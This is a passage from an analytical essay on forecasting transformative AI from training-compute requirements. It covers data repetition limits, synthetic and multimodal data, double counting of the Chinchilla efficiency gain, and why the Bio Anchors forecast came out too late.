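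About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check also ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The effective-data formula can't describe this, because in that formula repeating data never raises the loss. Chai and Xiong got a better fit by keeping the Chinchilla law and adding a penalty that depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The typical error of this version on 175 runs was 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data formula.

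The choice between these formulas matters a great deal for a target as small as 0.0045 nats. Under the effective-data formula, four epochs raise the data penalty by only 2–3%, and the penalty itself shrinks as models and datasets grow. Under Chai and Xiong's fit, repetition adds the same loss at every scale if the number of unique tokens per parameter is fixed. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, four epochs add about 0.0027 bits per byte, or 0.007 nats per token at four bytes per token, which is more than the whole target. Their fit uses models of at most 361 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the added loss would stay constant at the scale of these forecasts.

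The two teams also disagree about how much compute is useful when the supply of text is fixed. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss by using about 7,000 times the compute of a single-pass optimal run. Chai and Xiong's fit puts the limit far lower, at about 40 times for 500 million tokens, where the best model has 164 million parameters and trains for 5.3 epochs. Under their fit, using more compute than that makes the model worse.

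With 100 trillion different tokens, those multiples imply that training would stop being useful at about 2 × 10^31 and 10^29 FLOP. Both figures are below the refitted central estimate of 2.8 × 10^32, though they are very long extrapolations. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and they cite other work showing that regularisation (methods that discourage a model from memorising its training data) and combining several models can get more out of a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues also expected regularisation to stop the loss from rising.

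Larger models seem to benefit from fewer repetitions when the supply of text is fixed. In Chai and Xiong's tests on a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This trend is unfavorable for a brain-sized model, which would have less than one unique token per parameter. Training repeatedly on one part of the corpus before moving on to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out.

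A different kind of language model might learn more from each repeated pass over the same data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the effective-data formula to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to restore partly hidden text. The diffusion models performed better when data was the constraint. A forecast based on diffusion models would need its own constants, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to models that predict the next token.

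### Text written by models

In 2022 ESRogs, a commenter on Nardo's post, expected developers to get around the data limit by generating text with models and filtering it. Two years later, Villalobos and colleagues considered this one of the most promising options. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, producing the amount of data in the Direct Approach's refitted central estimate would take 500 years, though output could grow quickly.

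Generating synthetic text adds little to a compute estimate. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so if a model of the same size writes all the text and none of it is discarded, the total rises by a third. If filtering removes nine tokens out of ten, the total is about 4.3 times the compute for training alone, which is still a small increase next to the other uncertainties. How useful the text is for training remains an open question. The Chinchilla law can't be used to answer it, because the law treats every token as equally useful and assumes that all tokens come from the same source as the test text.

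The evidence on synthetic data that Villalobos and colleagues reviewed in 2024 was mixed. Models trained repeatedly on model output tend to produce more uniform and less realistic text, although mixing in human writing or using more varied data helps. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems using only synthetic data.

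Synthetic data suits some forecasts better than others. The Direct Approach requires a model to match human text almost perfectly, and text generated by an imperfect model contains that model's errors. Filtering can remove some of them, but only if the filter uses information about human writing that the model lacks. A model trained to do research on checked proofs and working programs could be transformative without ever meeting the Direct Approach's target. The compute it required would then depend little on its loss on human text.

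### Images, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video, counting each image and each second of video as 30 tokens. Adding the indexed web's text brings the total to about 2.2 quadrillion, a little over a third of the tokens needed to train a brain-sized model at 20 tokens per parameter. They conclude that images and video can't prevent a data shortage. Scientific data could be far more plentiful. They cite a forecast of 2 to 40 million terabytes of new genomic data a year by 2025, but nobody has shown that training on genomes helps a language model.

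For a compute estimate, how useful a code or video token is compared with a text token matters more than how many tokens there are. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language. Nobody has a comparable figure for video at the scale of these forecasts. If a video token were a tenth as useful as a text token, all the video on the web would add the equivalent of 135 trillion text tokens, but training on it would take ten times as much compute for the same benefit.

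Private text is another large source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but they doubt that developers will use all of this text. Doing so would seriously violate users' privacy, much of the writing is poor, and competing companies own different parts of it. It would also postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Nardo thought that companies such as Facebook, Google and Apple would gain an advantage over laboratories with no such data.

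### Learning from experience, and learning from less

Reinforcement learning also avoids the limit, because an agent produces new data whenever it acts. The supply then depends on compute and on having enough environments that can score the results. The Chinchilla law doesn't cover this kind of training, and the amount of data per parameter varies too much between tasks for its ratio to apply. A forecaster has to estimate the length of the tasks, as Cotra did, and the compute needed to run the environment, which 6ND leaves out. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from its own interactions with the world to go beyond what people already know.

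Better algorithms could also reduce the amount of text needed. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, but nobody knows how much of this comes from using data more efficiently. If all of it did, the existing stock would be enough for the Direct Approach's central target after about five years with the refitted constants, or ten with the published ones. If only a quarter did, it would take about 19 and 42 years respectively.

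## How should forecasts of dates count the efficiency gain?

Forecasts of dates already allow for better algorithms. The switch to the Chinchilla ratio was one such improvement, because it reaches the same loss with less compute. A forecaster who builds the ratio into the compute requirement and also uses a rate of algorithmic progress that includes the switch counts the gain twice. With realistic numbers, this mistake makes the forecast date about half a year to two years too early.

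### From a requirement to a date

For each future year, Epoch AI multiplies the amount it expects a developer to spend on one training run by the FLOP a dollar buys and by a factor for better algorithms. It forecasts transformative AI in the first year when this product, called effective compute, exceeds the requirement from the Direct Approach.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million and that hardware provided 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which implies a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The central requirement with the published constants, after Epoch AI's correction for overestimation, is about 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP, or 6.8 orders of magnitude more. According to Astral Codex Ten, Epoch measured 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute and 3.0-fold annual improvement in algorithms. At those combined rates, the gap closes in 6.6 years, around 2030.

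The full model draws each input from a distribution. It also caps spending at a share of world output and limits the total gain from algorithms, with a median limit of about five orders of magnitude. Its median date for transformative AI is 2029.

The model's default rate of algorithmic progress doesn't come from language models. Epoch AI took 0.4 orders of magnitude a year from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), then multiplied it by a guess at how progress towards transformative AI would compare. (Epoch AI states the requirement for 2023 algorithms, but the simulation counts progress from 2022. The extra year is worth only a few months.)

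### What the switch was worth

The usual measure of an algorithmic improvement is its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, the gain is threefold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated total progress by fitting a version of the Chinchilla formula to the published scores of 231 language models on Wikipedia and newspaper text. In their version, each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady rate every year. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times, though no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large.

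"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates the average pace of algorithmic progress with a method that can't isolate a single innovation, so it calculates the Chinchilla gain separately. The gain in compute efficiency was 1.75-fold for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold for one on the scale of PaLM. At the paper's average pace, a fourfold gain takes about 17 months.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the total efficiency gain by adding up the effects of individual innovations. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and Chinchilla, and removed recent innovations from them. Removing most of these made little difference. Removing four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, although their separate effects multiply to about 3.5. The efficiency advantage of transformers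 over LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, was much bigger and grew with scale, from about 6 times at a loss of 5.3 to 26 times at a loss of 4.4.

They calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla rather than measuring it by experiment. They used the published Chinchilla formula to compare the compute a developer would spend under the Kaplan advice with the least compute that reaches the same loss. The gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

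The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper accounted for a total gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, and a revision lowered this to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Chinchilla switch makes up about 16% of the revised total, and Ho and colleagues' fourfold gain from the switch makes up 14% of their own total. The agreement is encouraging, but Gundlach and colleagues' total is a long extrapolation from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860.

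The two teams' figures for the switch also diverge at larger compute budgets. In the table below, the third column applies Gundlach and colleagues' formula to each budget, and the last column compares each real model with the model that would reach the same loss with the least compute. Both columns use the published Chinchilla constants.

| Budget | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues' formula | Model as trained |
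|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 scale | 1.75 | 2 | |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | | 3.7 | |
| GPT-3 | | 11 | 3 |
| PaLM | 4 | 26 | 4 |

For PaLM's compute budget, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the Kaplan advice gives a model with 2.3 trillion parameters, more than four times PaLM's actual size. The 26-fold gain therefore uses a model that nobody built as its baseline. The fourfold gain better describes what developers gained in 2022, but it may still be too high, because the refitted constants reduce PaLM's saving to a factor of 1.7.

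### Gains that grow with compute

Under the same formula, the Chinchilla gain keeps rising after the switch. Near PaLM's scale, each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 2.7 times larger. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, models appear to improve about 1.8-fold a year relative to the Kaplan advice, even with no new discoveries, but not at all relative to a model that already uses the Chinchilla ratio. A forecast that takes its compute requirement from the Chinchilla law can't also count this growth, because the requirement already assumes the best division of compute between parameters and data at every scale.

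Scale affects the whole measured rate of algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the difference from the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025. Algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. At that fixed budget, the Chinchilla switch improves efficiency by only about 7%.

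*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) goes further and removes all scale-dependent gains, which leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 9% a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates progress of 16 to 60 times a year by tracking the least compute with which any model has reached a given capability. These figures measure different things, so a forecaster has to choose the one that matches the requirement.

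Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a statistical problem with Ho and colleagues' method. Developers with better algorithms may also spend more on compute. If the data doesn't record everything that made those algorithms better, the fit can't separate the effect of the algorithms from the effect of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that correcting for this could make the total gain ten times smaller.

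In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho himself mostly accepts Gundlach and colleagues' work. He had already warned in his 2024 paper that gains from better scaling laws depend on the compute used, and that the trend was not evidence that tiny models could match much larger ones.

### Counting the switch twice

Suppose a study finds that algorithms improved 3.0-fold a year for nine years, for a total of about 20,000-fold, and that a factor of ten came from a single change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. The other improvements amount to about 2,000-fold, or 2.3-fold a year. Projecting 3.0-fold a year for another nine years assumes a second tenfold gain from dividing compute better. If the forecast's compute requirement comes from the Chinchilla law, it already includes that gain.

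The next table applies this to the gap of 6.8 orders of magnitude above, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year.

| One-time gain removed | Years in the measured period | Remaining progress per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.0-fold | 6.6 |
| Fourfold | 9 | 2.6-fold | 7.0 |
| Tenfold | 9 | 2.3-fold | 7.4 |
| Fourfold | 4 | 2.1-fold | 7.7 |
| Tenfold | 4 | 1.7-fold | 8.7 |

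The length of the measured period matters about as much as the size of the gain. A rate measured from 2019 to 2023 spreads the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling over four years, so it inflates the forecast more than twice as much as a rate that spreads the same gain over nine years.

Epoch AI's default forecast avoids double counting the efficiency gain, perhaps by accident, because its rate of efficiency improvement comes from image classifiers and the Chinchilla study changed how developers train language models. A user who replaces that rate with Ho and colleagues' figure for language models introduces the double counting, even though the change looks like an obvious improvement.

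Bio Anchors also took its rate of progress from image classifiers, in this case models from 2012 to 2019, so the rate contains no measured gain from Chinchilla. But it is a forecast of all progress after 2020, which includes the switch to Chinchilla scaling in 2022. At the pace Cotra expected, the compute saved at GPT-3's loss equals about four years of progress with the published constants, or a little under two with the refitted ones. Someone who lowers the 2020 requirement because of Chinchilla should therefore count further progress only from 2022, because otherwise the same improvement would be counted twice.

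When an estimate fixes the model's size, as Bio Anchors does, the progress rate applied to it shouldn't include the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling. Ho and colleagues measure savings at a fixed loss, so their rate includes the compute saved by training a smaller model on more data. A forecaster who raises the Bio Anchors requirement for the extra data and then applies their rate would also subtract the saving from a smaller model, even though the estimate holds size fixed.

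### Whether one-time gains recur

The natural reply is that algorithmic progress has always consisted of one-time gains, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Removing the named improvements and assuming nothing replaces them would make almost any field look close to stagnant. Ho and colleagues' data gives this reply some support, since they found no clear slowdown after the transformer arrived, though they caution that their test could miss a modest change.

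The reply is reasonable, but it requires enough independent gains for an average to be meaningful. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the moves to transformers and to Chinchilla together account for 91% of progress up to 2025 on a logarithmic scale, and two events give little basis for estimating a yearly rate.

Dividing compute better between model size and training data also has a known limit, because developers have very little left to gain once they are near the optimum. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes Kaplan scaling as the one big mistake in otherwise well-chosen training settings, corrected in 2022. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for new architectures or training methods. There could be another mistake of the same size elsewhere in the training process, but a forecaster has no particular reason to expect one every nine years.

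Forecasts can reasonably include the switch to Chinchilla scaling in an average rate of efficiency gain measured over a decade or more, because it is one of several gains in that period. Including it is hard to defend if the average covers only the few years around 2022.

Sources also disagree about what scale dependence implies for the future. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a single multiplier for algorithms is wrong, but suggests that growing compute may have led researchers to methods that work best at large scale, and that they might have found others if compute had not grown. Forethought thinks the finding could push expectations either way. Progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, but larger training runs may allow improvements that nobody could have noticed with smaller ones, so past rates are a weaker guide in general.

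### Why the Bio Anchors date was late

In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks why Cotra's report, with so many sound premises, gave a date that now looks about twenty years too late. He doesn't mention the change from Kaplan to Chinchilla. His main explanation is that algorithms improved by 200% a year, not the 30% Cotra assumed. He attributes a smaller part of the error to growth in compute, because Cotra and Tom Davidson didn't account for training runs also getting longer.

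Alexander puts the gap at twelve orders of magnitude. We can compare the errors by using that gap and his growth figures, and ignoring limits on spending.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's rates | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Compute growth corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
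| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |
| Original rates, requirement 4.8 times higher | 3.6-fold | 22.8 |
| Original rates, requirement six times lower | 3.6-fold | 20.2 |

The last two rows show the Chinchilla revision. Holding model size fixed, as Cotra did, raises the average requirement by a factor of 4.8 and makes the date about a year later, so the old scaling law can't explain why her date was too late. Holding performance fixed lowers the requirement for a language model of her median size by a factor of six with the published constants, which would have made the date less than a year and a half earlier. With the refitted constants, the date would have been a few months earlier at most.

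The split between algorithms and compute is less certain than Alexander suggests. The 3.6-fold annual growth he attributes to both forecasters is faster than the roughly 2.4-fold implied by Cotra's trends after 2025. At 2.4-fold a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 31 years, which fits her median of 2050 better. Against that baseline, underestimating physical compute accounts for a little over 40% of the shortfall in growth.

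Chinchilla is part of the algorithmic progress that Cotra underestimated. If we remove a fourfold gain for Chinchilla from Ho and colleagues' nine-year total, their estimated rate of progress falls from about 3.0-fold to 2.6-fold a year, which is still twice what she assumed. Chinchilla therefore accounts for about a fifth of her error on algorithms.

Most of that error came from Cotra's evidence. She relied mainly on a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The requirement had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She then assumed even slower progress for transformative tasks, because researchers can't optimize for them directly as they can for a narrow benchmark. Alexander argues that AlexNet's performance was an easy target and that progress is faster on hard ones. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* supports this. The compute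 needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, some of the rapid efficiency gain at the frontier came from growing compute, because the same algorithms improve efficiency more at larger scales. The table's separate rows for compute and algorithms then partly measure the same thing.

### Compute requirements in current forecasts

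Forecasters were still using compute requirements to predict dates in 2025, when John Crox reran Davidson's model. His threefold rate of algorithmic progress probably includes the gain from the Chinchilla switch, but the examples above suggest that this changes the forecast date only by months.

Forecasters have since put more weight on what finished models can do. METR, a research organisation, measures the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would start to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks a few weeks to a few months long. He warns that the equivalent figure on METR's scale might be quite different. METR said in May 2026 that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks, so the guessed threshold is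 well outside the measured range.

He also argues from METR's results that Cotra's shortest horizon is ruled out, because models can already do tasks lasting seconds and aren't transformative. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the length of a data point in training, with METR's, which is the length of a task the trained model can finish. Models that learned mostly by predicting one token at a time now complete tasks lasting hours, which suggests that training on short data points can produce more capable models than Cotra expected in 2020.

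A forecast that extends METR's task-length trend needs no target loss or scaling law. The gain from the Chinchilla ratio is already included in the scores of models trained with it, and the forecast has no separate compute requirement, so the gain isn't counted twice. But the trend can still contain one-time gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Alexander sees the trend speed up at around the same time, in 2024. Deciding whether to project that faster pace is much like deciding whether to project a rate of efficiency improvement that includes Chinchilla.

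*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from a capability score based on many benchmarks instead of from loss. Its main method assumes that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute, and it leaves the possibility that the gain varies with compute to future work. Forethought expects that reinforcement learning after pretraining also works better at larger scale, but finds no conclusive evidence for this.

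Compute requirements still matter when a policy limits training compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, with the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that rate came from running scale-dependent algorithms on ever more compute, capabilities under the cap would improve more slowly than assumed. Developers already use the Chinchilla ratio, so it would not improve capabilities further under a fixed cap.
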